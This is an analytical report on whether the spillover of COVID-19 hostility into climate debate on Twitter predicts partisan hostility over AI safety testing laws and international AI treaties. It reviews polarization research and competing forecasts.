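# Does the spread of COVID-19 hostility into climate debate predict polarised reactions to AI safety rules and treaties?

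## The question and the terms it depends on

During the COVID-19 pandemic, people in many countries fought over masks, lockdowns and vaccines, and some of them carried the fight into other subjects, including climate change. Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2025) found in *Incivility in Public Health Policy Discussions Spills Over to Public Engagement* that climate posts on Twitter and Reddit tended to be more hostile when they mentioned COVID-19. Legislators and diplomats must now decide whether to require safety tests for the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems and whether to bind their countries by treaty. Will the people who fought over masks and vaccines, and then over climate, bring the same hostility to AI testing rules and AI treaties?

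Any answer depends on a few terms from political science. Several sound alike, and journalists and even pollsters often confuse them.

### Dislike, disagreement and sorting

Affective polarization means dislike and distrust of people who support the other political side, as distinct from disagreement over policy. An example is a father who would be unhappy if his daughter married someone from the other party, whatever that person thinks about taxes. Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues (2019) report in *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* that 4 to 5 per cent of Americans objected to such a marriage in 1960, and that a third of Democrats and half of Republicans did by 2010.

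The most common measure is the "feeling thermometer". Respondents rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and researchers subtract the rating of the other party from the rating of the respondent's own. The average difference rose from about 23 degrees in 1978 to about 41 in 2016, mainly because people came to feel colder towards the other party. Answers to the marriage question also partly reflect a dislike of political talk in the family, since objections fell sharply when researchers told respondents that the future in-law took little interest in politics.

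Partisan sorting happens when views on separate issues line up with party, so that one view predicts the others. *Party sorting to blame for political stalemate, says Stanford political scientist*, a Stanford News interview with the political scientist Morris Fiorina, gives abortion and guns as examples. As late as the early 1990s, many Republicans favoured abortion rights and many Democrats favoured gun rights, but such people are now scarcer. Sorting can happen without anyone becoming more extreme. If a Republican who favours abortion rights and a Democrat who opposes them swap parties, the national totals on abortion stay the same, but party becomes a better predictor of a person's opinion. Fiorina argues in *The Political Parties Have Sorted* that much of what Americans take for polarization is really sorting.

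Sorting matters here because it may increase dislike. Mason (2015), in *I Disrespectfully Agree*, treats party and ideology as social identities, more like supporting a football club than choosing an investment. A liberal Democrat's two identities align, while a conservative Democrat has ties to both camps. Psychologists have found that people with aligned identities are less tolerant of outsiders and react more strongly to threats. Mason therefore expected sorting to increase bias, political activism and anger even among people with moderate opinions, and American election surveys supported this. Iyengar and colleagues accept most of this but add that distance on the issues also contributes to dislike, so the two kinds of polarization are separate but related.

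### From insults to cleavages

Incivility is rude, insulting or disrespectful language towards others in a discussion, such as a reply that calls a climate scientist a fraud and an idiot. Researchers cannot read millions of posts individually, so they use a toxicity score, which is a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely readers are to find a post rude enough to make them leave the discussion.

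Affective polarization is a feeling about a group. Incivility, a property of what people write, is imperfect evidence of that feeling, since a person may be rude to a company, a scientist or nobody in particular. There is some reason to connect the two, because *Public Health Messaging on Twitter During the COVID-19 Pandemic* cites research in which Twitter users showed more anger, disgust and toxicity towards members of the other party than towards their own.

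Spillover occurs when hostility from one public issue carries over into discussion of another, as when a man furious about vaccine mandates calls a stranger a "sheep" for supporting a carbon tax. Iyengar and colleagues use the word more broadly, for party feeling that reaches into private life. In one experiment they describe, participants chose between two school-leavers for a scholarship, and about four in five Democrats and four in five Republicans picked the applicant from their own party. The rest of this report uses only the narrower sense, because the AI question is about whether hostility passes from one public issue to another.

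A political cleavage is a lasting division between social or political groups that shapes their views on many issues. One example is the split between people who welcome international governance and people who want national control over outside forces. Marks, Attewell and colleagues (2021), in *Cleavage Theory*, trace this split in Europe to reforms that opened states to trade, immigration and international authority from the 1990s. They call it a cleavage because the two sides differ in social background. In surveys across 24 European countries from 2002 to 2016, about 55 per cent of green-party voters had education beyond secondary school, against about 22 per cent of voters for radical nationalist parties. The social make-up of the American divide may differ.

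This report refers repeatedly to two sets of beliefs. Anti-internationalist populism is the belief that international bodies and global elites take power from ordinary people and nations. A typical claim is that the United Nations promotes climate policy to control governments. Anti-corporate populism is the belief that large companies and their owners enrich themselves at ordinary people's expense. For example, a voter might complain that AI billionaires are getting rich by putting everyone else out of work.

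An elite cue is a signal to supporters from a party leader or other prominent figure about which position their side takes. For example, a president gives an elite cue by refusing on camera to wear a mask.

### How hostility could travel between issues

Narimanzadeh and colleagues explain spillover as a product of sorting, which begins when leaders take opposed positions on a new issue. In 2020 Democrats in the US Congress tweeted about threats to public health and about American workers, while Republicans tweeted about China, business and reopening the economy. *The Partisan Impact on Local Government Dissemination of COVID-19 Information* summarises research in which the wording of a COVID-19 tweet was enough to identify its author's party 76 per cent of the time.

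Supporters then sort themselves to match. A Hoover Institution essay describes sorting as top-down and often slow. The parties in Congress began to sort in the late 1950s, but voters showed little sign of it until the 1980s. The public divided over COVID-19 more quickly, within months.

When party leaders do not split over an issue, their supporters may not either. Merkley, Bridgman and colleagues (2020), in *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus*, read 1,260 tweets about COVID-19 by Canadian members of parliament and found none that called the danger exaggerated. They also surveyed 2,499 Canadians in early April 2020. After controlling for ideology and demographics, they found that supporters of the three main national parties did not differ significantly in how serious they thought the virus was or how much they kept their distance from others. There was still an ideological difference,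 with consistently right-wing respondents scoring 0.71 on a 0-to-1 scale of perceived severity and consistently left-wing respondents 0.87. The study covers only the first weeks of the pandemic, and Canada differs from the United States in many ways besides how its politicians behaved.

An experiment provides stronger evidence of cause and effect. In *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies*, Flores, Cole and colleagues (2022) showed nearly 13,000 people in seven countries a pandemic policy and varied who had supposedly proposed it. Liberals and conservatives both supported the same policy more when it was attributed to their own side, and Americans were not unusual in this. Policies attributed to nonpartisan experts or to coalitions of both sides won broader support. A follow-up with 2,463 Americans found the same pattern for plans to share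 vaccines with other countries, which is about as close as pandemic research gets to a question about treaties.

Once supporters have sorted on several issues, their views on those issues become linked. A person's view of vaccines now helps predict their party, and their party helps predict their view of carbon taxes. The link is stronger when the same cleavage underlies both issues. Someone who distrusts the World Health Organization as a tool of global elites already has a reason to distrust a United Nations climate agreement.

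At this point a cue from one issue can trigger hostility in another. A mention of vaccines in an argument about emissions now also identifies the writer as one of *them*, and readers respond to the group as much as to the argument. There is less evidence for this last step than for the earlier ones. Flores and colleagues found that feelings towards politicians and experts went together with support for their policies, but they did not measure how respondents treated fellow citizens who disagreed. The main evidence for that is the language of the climate posts themselves.

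### Majority support, a partisan gap and hostility

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 per cent of Democrats and 60 per cent of Republicans support a law on AI safety testing. Majorities in both parties support the law, but there is also a partisan gap of 20 points. A partisan gap is the difference in percentage points between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who give the same survey answer. A newspaper could accurately report either that the parties agree on AI testing or that they are divided.

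Neither would have learned whether supporters and opponents dislike each other. The poll would look the same whether the 40 per cent of Republicans who do not support the law thought its supporters were sensible people who had overrated a risk or enemies of the country.

In the invented figures, opinion on the law is only weakly sorted by party. If the parties are equal in size and everyone who does not support the law opposes it, 80 of every 140 supporters are Democrats and 60 are Republicans. Anyone who assumes that a stranger who praises the law is a Democrat will be wrong 43 per cent of the time. If support were 90 per cent among Democrats and 10 per cent among Republicans, the same guess would be right nine times in ten, and people could usually infer a person's party from their opinion about AI testing. A gap of 20 points leaves rather little scope for the mechanism described in the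 previous section.

Even a large gap does not prove that dislike produced it. Druckman, Klar and colleagues (2020), in *How Affective Polarization Shapes Americans' Political Beliefs*, point out that Republicans might have seen different information about COVID-19 or cared more about economic stability. To separate dislike from these other causes, they used a measure of it taken before the pandemic, in a July 2019 survey. In April 2020 they surveyed the same people again, asking a random half to judge President Trump's response to the virus and the other half to judge the response of "the United States".

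Democrats with little dislike of Republicans rated the country and Trump differently. The statistical model estimates these ratings at 2.42 for the country and 1.96 for Trump, on a scale from 1 to 4. For Democrats with the most dislike, the estimates were 1.16 and 1.05, too close to tell apart. Republicans showed the same pattern in the opposite direction. People who strongly disliked the other party treated the country, a fairly neutral object, as a partisan one.

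Quarrels over COVID-19 could not have created the dislike, because it was measured early. Some other trait that goes along with dislike could still explain the result, since nobody can assign dislike at random. The result still bears directly on AI, because a new testing agency with no party label is more like "the United States" in this experiment than like "Trump".

### What a prediction about AI would require

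AI safety regulation here means domestic rules intended to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. A law might, for example, require a developer to let outside experts test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and to delay the release until the model passes. An international AI treaty is a binding agreement between states to limit, ban or inspect some kind of AI development or use. States might agree to cap the computing power used to train any single system, and to admit foreign inspectors to their data centres. The two measures could provoke different resentments, because a testing law gives a national government power over private companies, while such a treaty gives outsiders a say in what happens on national soil.

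The claim that the COVID-19 and climate pattern *predicts* the reaction to such measures is stronger than the claim that the reaction will be unpleasant. American politics was hostile before the pandemic, and some people would be rude about AI online regardless of how the pandemic had affected climate debate.

The claim depends on a shared cause. If opposed leaders and sorted supporters produced the hostility over COVID-19, the claim requires the same process to be at work on AI. If the anger came mostly from things peculiar to the pandemic, such as closed schools and compulsory vaccination, there is no reason to expect it again over model testing.

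The prediction also depends on AI rules dividing people along the same lines as COVID-19 and climate policy. Narimanzadeh and colleagues trace part of the spillover to anti-internationalist populism, which already linked opposition to climate policy with vaccine hesitancy. They say they cannot tell what would happen between issues with a weaker link or none. An AI treaty might well divide people along the same lines. A domestic testing law might divide them differently, because a voter who resents global institutions may resent technology companies just as much, and that resentment would incline them towards the law.

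Finally, testing the claim requires an observable sign in AI debate that could also fail to appear. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff suggest where to look for one in *How New Issues Become Polarized*. They studied AI laws in American state legislatures from 2019 to 2022, before the parties had settled on positions, and identified four triggers that can turn a new issue into a partisan one: how politicians define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who speaks for the proposal, and which existing policy area it becomes attached to. For example, a bill may pass without a partisan fight if academics present it as a product safety measure, but not if it becomes attached to a dispute over policing or race.

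These triggers concern party conflict over policy, so they give early warning of a partisan gap and of sorting, but hostility has to be measured separately. If hostility in AI debate has the same source as the hostility that linked COVID-19 to climate, AI posts that mention vaccines, climate or the World Health Organization should be more hostile than other AI posts by the same people. Dislike of the other party, measured before AI became a political issue, should also predict later opinions of AI rules, as it predicted opinions of the national response to COVID-19. If the anger instead falls mainly on companies, with Democrats and Republicans on both sides of the argument, it has a different source.

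## How far the COVID-19 and climate finding can be generalised

Narimanzadeh and colleagues used keywords to find climate posts that mentioned COVID-19, and a classifier to give each post a toxicity score. Their Twitter data run from February 2019 to August 2021. Climate posts that mentioned COVID-19 tended to be more toxic than those that did not, and hostility towards international organisations rose. The researchers conclude from this that hostility over the pandemic spilled over into the climate debate. They may well be right, but their measurements alone do not establish it, which matters when using the finding to predict reactions to a third issue such as AI safety rules.

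Hostility has moved from COVID-19 to climate only if someone is more hostile about climate than they would have been without the pandemic. A hostile post that mentions both issues may not show this. Suppose a man posts that the idiots behind the lockdown will use climate change as an excuse to take away his car. A keyword search counts this as a climate post that mentions COVID-19, and the classifier gives the whole post one toxicity score. The post raises the average toxicity of climate discussion, but the man is angry about the lockdown and may think no worse of climate campaigners than he did in 2019. Or suppose a woman who has despised climate sceptics for years notices that many of them also refuse vaccines, and adds this to her insults. She was already hostile to them before the pandemic.

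Climate tweets that mentioned COVID-19 drew toxic replies sooner, even after controlling for whether the opening tweet was toxic, but those replies could have been about the pandemic. A separate analysis addresses that problem by excluding every tweet with a COVID-19 keyword. In it, the researchers compared climate tweets that contained a name from a list of international organisations and prominent figures with climate tweets that did not. The gap in toxicity between the two still grew early in the pandemic.

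The keyword list used to filter out COVID-19 tweets lacks "quarantine" and "plandemic", so some tweets about the pandemic probably stayed in. The search also ignored word boundaries for most terms, so a tweet threatening to "unmask" climate scientists counted as a mention of masks. These errors probably matter little, because the result held when the researchers put all the COVID-19 tweets back.

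### Would any second quarrel have done the same?

People who bring a second political fight into a conversation may be ruder whatever the fight is about. The best evidence for this is Hanley and Durumeric's *Twits, Toxic Tweets, and Tribal Tendencies* (2025). They collected 89.6 million tweets that 43,151 American accounts posted during 2022, and grouped the toxic ones into 5,288 topics. Users who took part in topics of more varied political leaning tended to be more toxic, with a correlation of 0.19. An earlier version of the paper also reports a correlation of 0.32 between a user's toxicity and the political range of the accounts they mentioned. Whether the user was on the left or the right made almost no difference.

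None of the ten topics with the most toxic tweets was about COVID-19. They included Joe Biden's presidency, the war in Ukraine, abortion and the claim that the 2020 election was stolen. A climate tweet that mentioned abortion might therefore have been just as toxic as one that mentioned vaccines. Toxic political talk is not limited to the United States. In *Patterns of partisan toxicity and engagement reveal the common structure*, Falkenberg, Zollo and colleagues (2024) started from all 375 million public tweets from a single day in September 2022. In each of the nine countries they examined, mentions of political accounts were more toxic than mentions of apolitical ones.

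Narimanzadeh and colleagues have a good reply, because they also fitted a model with account fixed effects, which compares each account only with itself. If somebody posts forty climate tweets and ten of them mention vaccines, the model compares those ten with the other thirty. Tweets that mentioned COVID-19 were still more toxic. Hanley and Durumeric compared users with one another, so their correlations cannot explain a difference within a single user's tweets. The correlations are also modest. A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation between users, and the topics that drew the most politically mixed users were hardly more toxic than the rest.

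Climate tweets that mentioned COVID-19 were no more toxic than other climate tweets until June 2020. Mentioning a second subject doesn't seem to have made climate tweets more toxic until that subject became partisan.

But neither reply shows that COVID-19 was special. The same user might be equally rude when a climate tweet mentions guns or immigration. Narimanzadeh and colleagues did not make that comparison, and it would be the most useful one to add. If the scores matched, the lesson would be that partisan subjects make each other's discussions ruder. This effect would not require a shared populist belief, and it would apply to almost any new issue the parties chose to fight over.

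### Who was posting

Of the 5.5 million accounts in Narimanzadeh and colleagues' main Twitter data, 2.0 million posted about climate only before the pandemic, 2.1 million only during it, and 1.3 million in both periods. Comparing climate discussion before and after March 2020 therefore largely means comparing different people.

This only slightly weakens the finding about tweets that mention both issues. The model behind that finding uses only tweets from August 2020 to August 2021, after the early leavers had gone. It also controls for whether an account was active before the pandemic, and the version with account fixed effects compares tweets from the same account.

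The finding about international organisations could more easily be explained by a change in who was tweeting. It rests on 37 million tweets from the whole period, and the researchers report no account fixed effects for this model. They adjusted the margins of error for repeated posts by the same account, but this does not keep the same people in the sample. Newcomers could produce the result only if they were especially rude about the United Nations, the World Health Organization and the other names on the list. If they were equally rude in all their climate tweets, toxicity would rise overall, but the gap between tweets that mention those names and tweets that don't would stay the same.

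It is quite possible that some people who already hated global institutions because of the pandemic simply joined the climate debate. At the Paris climate summit of 2015, only three of the 300 most retweeted accounts in the Twitter discussion belonged to the camp that was mostly sceptical of climate action. At the Glasgow summit of 2021, 56 did, and only six of those concentrated on climate. The others included politicians, right-wing media and campaigners against COVID-19 restrictions.

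The pandemic helped make the climate debate more hostile, but it is unclear whether this counts as spillover. If the hostility came from angry people joining the debate, nobody's feelings about climate need have changed. Those people can leave when they find something else to be angry about, whereas people who have come to dislike their opponents may go on disliking them for years.

### Rudeness without a target

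A toxicity score also does not show whom the writer was insulting or which party the writer supported. Hanley and Durumeric report that tweets about the Republican senators Thom Tillis, John Cornyn and Mitch McConnell became more toxic during 2022 as more right-leaning users joined in, largely because those users thought the senators were not conservative enough. A researcher who saw only the scores might have mistaken this for hostility between the parties.

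Narimanzadeh and colleagues print examples of abuse that each side of the climate debate aimed at the other, but these examples cannot show how common such tweets were. Falkenberg and colleagues identified the targets of messages by sorting users into camps according to which politicians they retweeted. In all nine countries they studied, messages to the other camp were more toxic than messages within a camp.

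Bassolas, Massachs and colleagues (2025), in *Multifaceted polarization and information reliability in climate change discussions on social media*, took a similar approach to four climate discussions, including one about the 2022 UN climate summit with roughly 1.35 million users. Groups with different views seldom retweeted each other but often mentioned each other, and the mentions were frequently antagonistic. So rudeness in climate debate often crosses group lines, but neither of these studies tested whether mentions of COVID-19 made it worse.

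Narimanzadeh and colleagues' list of international organisations raises a similar difficulty, because it includes George Soros and Bill Gates alongside the World Health Organization, the United Nations and the World Economic Forum. This grouping suits the paper's purpose, since people who believe in a plot by global elites tend to put institutions and billionaires in the same story, but it makes the result hard to apply elsewhere. Gates became a frequent target of vaccine opponents in 2020, and a rise in abuse of him alone could widen the gap without anyone thinking worse of the United Nations. Separate results for institutions and individuals would show whether the gap also holds for institutions alone.

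According to their supplement, the researchers counted "WHO" only when at least 70 per cent of the letters in the tweet were capitals, in order to exclude tweets that used the pronoun "who" in all capitals. As worded, the rule does the opposite, excluding a normally capitalised sentence about the WHO and keeping "WHO DO THESE PEOPLE THINK THEY ARE". Requiring *less* than 70 per cent capitals would fit the stated aim.

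The most likely explanation is an error in the write-up. If the error is in the code instead, the list would have missed many real references to the organisation, though it would still have caught its full name and Twitter handle. It would also have picked up some angry tweets in capitals that had nothing to do with international issues, but these would distort the trend only if they became more common or more toxic during the pandemic. The authors promise to publish their code, which would show which rule they used.

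### The return to earlier levels

The extra hostility towards international organisations did not last. The gap in toxicity peaked in the second quarter of 2020 and was back at its late-2019 level by the third quarter of 2021.

Some of the early rise may have been unrelated to the virus. Climate-sceptic activity on Twitter had been growing since 2019 and peaked again in January 2020, during the Australian bushfires. The World Economic Forum also meets at Davos each January, and "Davos" is on the keyword list. The data begin in February 2019, so there is no earlier January for comparison. These factors might explain part of the increase in the first quarter, but not the higher peak in the second, after the World Health Organization had declared a pandemic.

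The fall is harder to interpret because it came while people were still fighting bitterly over COVID-19. In early summer 2021, as the Delta variant spread, climate tweets that mentioned the pandemic were becoming more toxic again. If the same anger had caused both patterns, they should have risen and fallen together. Perhaps the arguments had by then moved to employers' vaccine rules and school masks, in which global bodies played little part.

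This evidence is thin because it comes from a single incomplete quarter, with data ending on 26 August 2021. Hostility could have risen again at the Glasgow summit that November. Still, the data do not support the idea that the pandemic left climate debate permanently more hostile towards international organisations. The underlying sorting may have lasted, which would make it easier for hostility to flare up again. A forecast about a dispute several years later has to rely on that sorting, which is a weaker legacy than lasting hostility.

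### Vaccines

Surveys about vaccines provide better evidence that the pandemic changed opinion on other subjects, but they measured attitudes rather than how people treated those who disagreed with them.

*COVID-19 Spillover Effects onto General Vaccine Attitudes* (Lunz Trujillo, Green and colleagues, 2024) used online surveys of American adults from July 2020 to March 2022, most of which had more than 20,000 respondents. People's views of the COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, when the first doses arrived, helped to predict how their views of vaccines in general changed over the next 15 months. Those general views became more favourable among the political left and people with at least two doses, and less favourable among the political right and the unvaccinated.

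A separate survey asked about vaccines against cancer and Lyme disease that were still in development. People who did not intend to have the COVID-19 vaccine were also less willing to take these, even after the researchers adjusted for general scepticism about vaccines. This part of the study is the most relevant to new political issues, because few people could have had settled opinions about products that did not yet exist. However, the survey measured both attitudes at one time, so an unmeasured trait could explain both.

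LaCour and Bell (2024) also found that negative attitudes spread from COVID-19 vaccines to other vaccines. They point out that people had reasons to judge the COVID-19 vaccines separately. These vaccines had arrived unusually fast, and some used messenger RNA, a technology nobody had used on such a scale before. A person could have distrusted them for those reasons and still trusted the measles vaccine.

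Spillover can also make attitudes more favourable. *Spillover effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on attitudes to influenza* (2023) found that more people in Finland had or wanted the influenza vaccine during the pandemic than before it. Respondents also thought influenza more dangerous and vaccination against it safer and more useful. For childhood vaccines, only the perception of safety improved. A pandemic evidently does not have to move political sides apart on related subjects, as happened in the United States.

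Lunz Trujillo and colleagues name three conditions for attitudes to pass from one subject to another: the first subject must be constantly on people's minds, it must arouse strong emotion, and the second subject must resemble it. They add that the kind of argument matters, since "Nobody should tell me what to put in my body" applies to every vaccine, while "This vaccine is too new" applies to only one. They cite earlier research in which news about rising crime affected attitudes to terrorism, another security issue, but not to other prominent political issues. Their own experiment on these pathways was somewhat inconclusive. Reminding people of COVID-19 vaccine mandates increased support for childhood vaccines, especially when the reminder used general terms.

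### Support for climate policy

Climate policy is much less closely related to COVID-19 than one vaccine is to another, and in the surveys, linking the two did little to reduce support. In *The politics of intersecting crises*, Bergquist, De Roche and colleagues (2021) asked 1,695 Americans and 1,058 Canadians to choose between pairs of COVID-19 recovery packages whose contents varied at random. Adding green measures made a package more popular in both countries. For several measures, such as retraining for fossil fuel workers, the American gain came from Democrats, but the researchers found no sign that any of them reduced support among Republicans.

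The American survey took place in April 2021, during the year in which climate posts that mentioned COVID-19 were more toxic than others. Both findings can be true because most people who would accept clean energy in a recovery bill never post about it, and those who post about climate and vaccines together are a small and unusual group. The survey also asked about public spending, which is easier to like than a carbon tax or a ban. The toxic posts are not good evidence that linking COVID-19 and climate had turned the public against climate policy.

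Bergquist and colleagues also followed Canadians from December 2019 to April 2020. They found no significant effect of local COVID-19 cases on how important people thought climate change was, or on support for carbon pricing, although with only 834 and 505 observations they could have missed a small effect. Yet in their review of earlier work, Narimanzadeh and colleagues note that studies of the pandemic consistently found attention shifting away from climate. People apparently talked less about climate without caring less about it. This loss of attention is not evidence of hostility. If casual users left and only the committed stayed, climate discussion as a whole might have become ruder, but this alone would not make posts that mention COVID-19 ruder than the rest.

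Twitter users who discussed the UN climate summits can be ranked by whose posts they shared. On that measure, they did not divide into two clear camps at any summit from 2014 to 2019, but they did by 2021. The division remained when tweets about COVID-19 were removed, and it came mostly from growth in right-wing activity, which had quadrupled relative to pro-climate activity since 2015. Sceptical activity began to grow in 2019, so the pandemic cannot have started that growth. Because the ranking measures sharing rather than insults, it is evidence that two camps formed but gives little indication of how much they disliked each other.

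Politicians and campaigners sometimes used COVID-19 to argue for climate action rather than against it. In *Hijacking or helping?*, Kammerer, Baker and colleagues (2025) examined 2,647 statements about climate policy in German and Swiss newspapers in 2020. They found 264 that used an argument about COVID-19, of which 187 argued for more climate action, for instance by calling for green conditions on recovery money. Business groups and conservative parties mostly avoided linking the two issues, probably because they gained nothing from drawing attention to climate. Such arguments had almost vanished by 2021, when the researchers found only six in the whole year.

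People in Germany and Switzerland argued fiercely over lockdowns and vaccination, but these arguments cut across the usual divide on climate, and Green voters disagreed with one another about vaccines. In such a country it is hard to predict a stranger's opinion of a carbon tax from their opinion of the vaccine, and readers have less reason to treat a writer as an enemy for mentioning their view of the vaccine. Kammerer and colleagues did not measure hostility, and they warn against applying their results to the more polarised media of the United States. But their cases suggest that a bitter dispute over the pandemic and a familiar one over climate are not enough to produce the pattern seen on Twitter.

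### What a third issue would need

Narimanzadeh and colleagues' study is the only one of these to offer evidence that hostility itself spread from COVID-19 to another issue. If its explanation is right, a third issue would have to resemble climate policy in several respects before anyone could expect the same result.

For the finding to apply to AI safety rules and treaties, party leaders would have to take opposite sides on them, and their supporters would have to follow. In the spring of 2020, before this had happened with COVID-19, climate tweets that mentioned the disease were no more toxic than those that didn't.

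For the finding to apply to AI, the opponents of AI safety rules would also have to be largely the same people who opposed earlier measures. Germany and Switzerland did not show this kind of overlap, because people on each side of the climate debate disagreed among themselves about vaccination.

People would need a general principle or a common enemy to connect AI policy with COVID-19 and climate policy. Resentment of global institutions can connect them, but a complaint that a particular rule costs too much applies only to that rule. The principle also has to lead people to the same position on each proposal. Distrust of the powerful may not, since it could lead people to oppose a proposal that strengthens an international body and support one that restrains a rich company.

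Timing also matters, because COVID-19 and climate were in the news together and the extra hostility towards international organisations disappeared within about 18 months. AI regulation became prominent for most voters only after the pandemic dispute had cooled. Any spillover into that debate would therefore require the old hostility to revive, or depend on the division of voters into opposing camps that the pandemic left behind.

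Finally, enough people would have to link the new issue to COVID-19 in what they write. If only one post in a thousand about the new issue mentioned vaccines, those posts could be very hostile without much affecting the debate as a whole.

If the explanation is general political toxicity, most of these conditions would not be needed. A new issue would only have to become partisan, and discussions of it would turn ruder whenever someone brought up another partisan issue, whether vaccines, abortion or Ukraine. Hostility would then be easier to predict, but COVID-19 and climate would matter no more to the prediction than other partisan issues.

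## Three forecasts for AI safety and the arguments for each

People who follow AI safety disagree about whether it will become as polarised as climate change and COVID-19. Some expect the hostility around those two subjects to spread to AI safety. Others expect support from both parties to last, because Democrats and Republicans both worry about AI and blame the companies that build it. Still others think the outcome depends on the measure, and expect voters to support domestic safety tests but divide over international treaties.

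Much of the argument takes place in newsletters and on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. Many of the writers want stricter rules, so their forecasts of hostility are often also warnings to their own side.

### The case for inherited hostility

The argument begins with similarities between the climate and AI safety debates. Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, notes that both centre on a point of no return. For climate it is a temperature beyond which the damage cannot be undone, and for AI it is the moment when systems begin to improve themselves. In both debates experts have raised the alarm, the solution requires countries to act together, and the threat comes from large companies that put profit first. COVID-19 shared some of these features, since it also required people to trust experts and accept restrictions for the common good.

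*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, a LessWrong essay, uses climate change to explain how AI safety could become partisan. Climate campaigners had a message with nearly universal appeal, that we should save the planet for our children. But carbon taxes and drilling limits threatened particular industries, which spent decades and billions of dollars presenting climate as a left-wing cause. The proposed solutions also resembled policies the left already wanted, such as regulation and international coordination. Activists then took positions on many other issues, and sceptical Republicans concluded that climate policy was part of a package they disliked. AI safety campaigners could meet the same resistance, because they want governments to restrain some of the world's richest companies and sign treaties with rival powers. The essay calls bipartisanship "an unstable equilibrium" that opponents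 will try to upset.

The next premise is that opinion on new issues tends to split by party once the public notices them. Americans discussed gun control mainly as a matter of crime prevention until the late 1970s, when the National Rifle Association turned from hunting and marksmanship to defending the right to bear arms. Jacobson and colleagues describe the early stages of a similar change in AI policy. They surveyed 129 state legislative offices in late 2021 and early 2022, and did case studies of AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Support crossed party lines, even for some fairly contentious rules, partly because neither party yet owned the issue and sponsors could place a bill in an uncontroversial policy area. Cross-party support became harder to win as AI became linked to subjects the parties already fought over, lobbyists organised, and legislators moved from mild measures to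 stricter ones. Only about 2 per cent of the legislators they contacted took part in the survey, so the case studies are the better evidence.

Public attention could speed this up. *AI populism's warning shots* predicts that most people arguing about AI will care less about the technology than about how it affects their existing beliefs and political aims. In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht expects popular arguments against AI to become tied to whatever already dominates politics, such as fear for jobs or the left's dislike of President Trump.

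*AI Politics, Polarization, and Chaos*, another LessWrong essay, makes the most explicit comparison with the pandemic, placing AI safety where pandemic safety stood just before COVID-19. It argues that AI threatens the jobs of professionals and other knowledge workers, who lean left, while business owners gain from lower labour costs and manual workers gain from cheap medical and legal advice. The essay therefore predicts that the left will demand regulation and the right will resist it. It also predicts that both sides will attack safety researchers, calling them tools of the capitalists if they make AI easier to control and luddites or Chinese agents if they report that it is dangerous.

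Sorting makes hostility more likely, though not inevitable. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, cite climate and COVID-19 as cases in which division weakened the response to a shared problem. They explain that sorting makes people easier to stereotype and leaves fewer "surprising validators", people who hold an unexpected view for their group and so help each side understand the other. A conservative pastor who campaigns for AI testing would be one. Bristow and colleagues write mainly about quarrels among AI researchers, and they offer a warning rather than a prediction.

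The weakest part of this case is the idea that new issues become partisan by default. People remember issues that turned into fights more readily than those that were settled quietly. Ozone depletion had every feature in the comparison: scientists warned of a danger nobody could see, governments restricted useful chemicals, and countries signed a treaty. Yet it largely stayed out of party conflict in the United States, and industry helped to work out a solution. Resembling climate change is therefore not enough to make an issue partisan, and the behaviour of companies and party leaders probably matters more.

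The economic argument is also shaky, because a bricklayer who gets cheap legal advice from a chatbot may still resent the data centre next door. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* argues that the politics of AI will depend on whom people believe it helps and harms. In its survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, many saw AI as a threat to consumers and workers, and these beliefs already lined up with political preferences. This supports the forecast of sorting, but it doesn't show that people who disagree about AI dislike each other or that COVID-19 contributed to the divide.

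### The case for lasting cross-party support

Concern about AI comes from both parties. Michigan Public (2026) reports that legislators in most states want to regulate AI, and that Democrats and Republicans are cooperating on it while Congress is deadlocked. In the same report, the political scientist David Primo says that big technology companies have "scrambled the typical ideological alignments of the left and the right". The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* also describes calls for regulation from both sides.

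A Senate vote in 2025 tested this support. Republicans had proposed a moratorium on states enforcing their own AI laws, and 99 senators voted to remove it. Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, attributes the result to genuine popular opposition, which reached senators through right-wing figures such as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Senator Marsha Blackburn. Hale (2026), in *Senator Bernie Sanders and Trump ally Steve Bannon unite*, reports that Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders have both called for more oversight of AI.

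Saunders offers an explanation for these alliances in *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*. Saunders argues that by 2024 the main division in American politics was between cosmopolitans and populists rather than left and right, and that education was the best predictor of a voter's side. The division does not match the parties exactly, because the Democrats still have a populist wing that includes many of Sanders's supporters. A populist complaint about AI can therefore appeal to people in both parties.

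Republican leaders may find such complaints awkward. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) argues that Trump's order on AI served economic elites at the expense of consumer protections that populists want. If so, some of Trump's voters have a reason to disagree with him about AI.

The forecast of lasting support also depends on whom populists blame. During the pandemic, a shopkeeper who felt pushed around by powerful people could blame the officials who had closed the shop. In a dispute over AI, people who feel this way may blame the AI company's owners and see the regulator as an ally. This anti-corporate populism would increase support for safety rules, whereas anti-internationalist populism increased opposition to climate policy.

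Some participants in the LessWrong debate think climate is a poor comparison for AI safety. They argue that climate policy has wide international support and is much less partisan in most countries than in the United States. In their view, people who expect AI safety to follow the same course as climate policy are explaining a worldwide problem through American politics, and practical obstacles have held back climate action more than polarization has. A commenter on *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* gives the example of Reform UK, a right-wing British party whose prospective voters are split almost evenly over climate action. The German and Swiss debates also fit this objection, since COVID-19 and climate divided people there along different lines.

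Defenders of the comparison reply that climate did become partisan in the United States, where doubts about human-caused warming grew even as the evidence strengthened. Several of the leading AI companies are American, so a deadlock in Washington could affect everyone. Another participant adds that climate change turned out to be easier to tackle than people had feared, without much government intervention. If AI safety depends more heavily on governments, polarization would do more damage, though that does not make polarization more likely.

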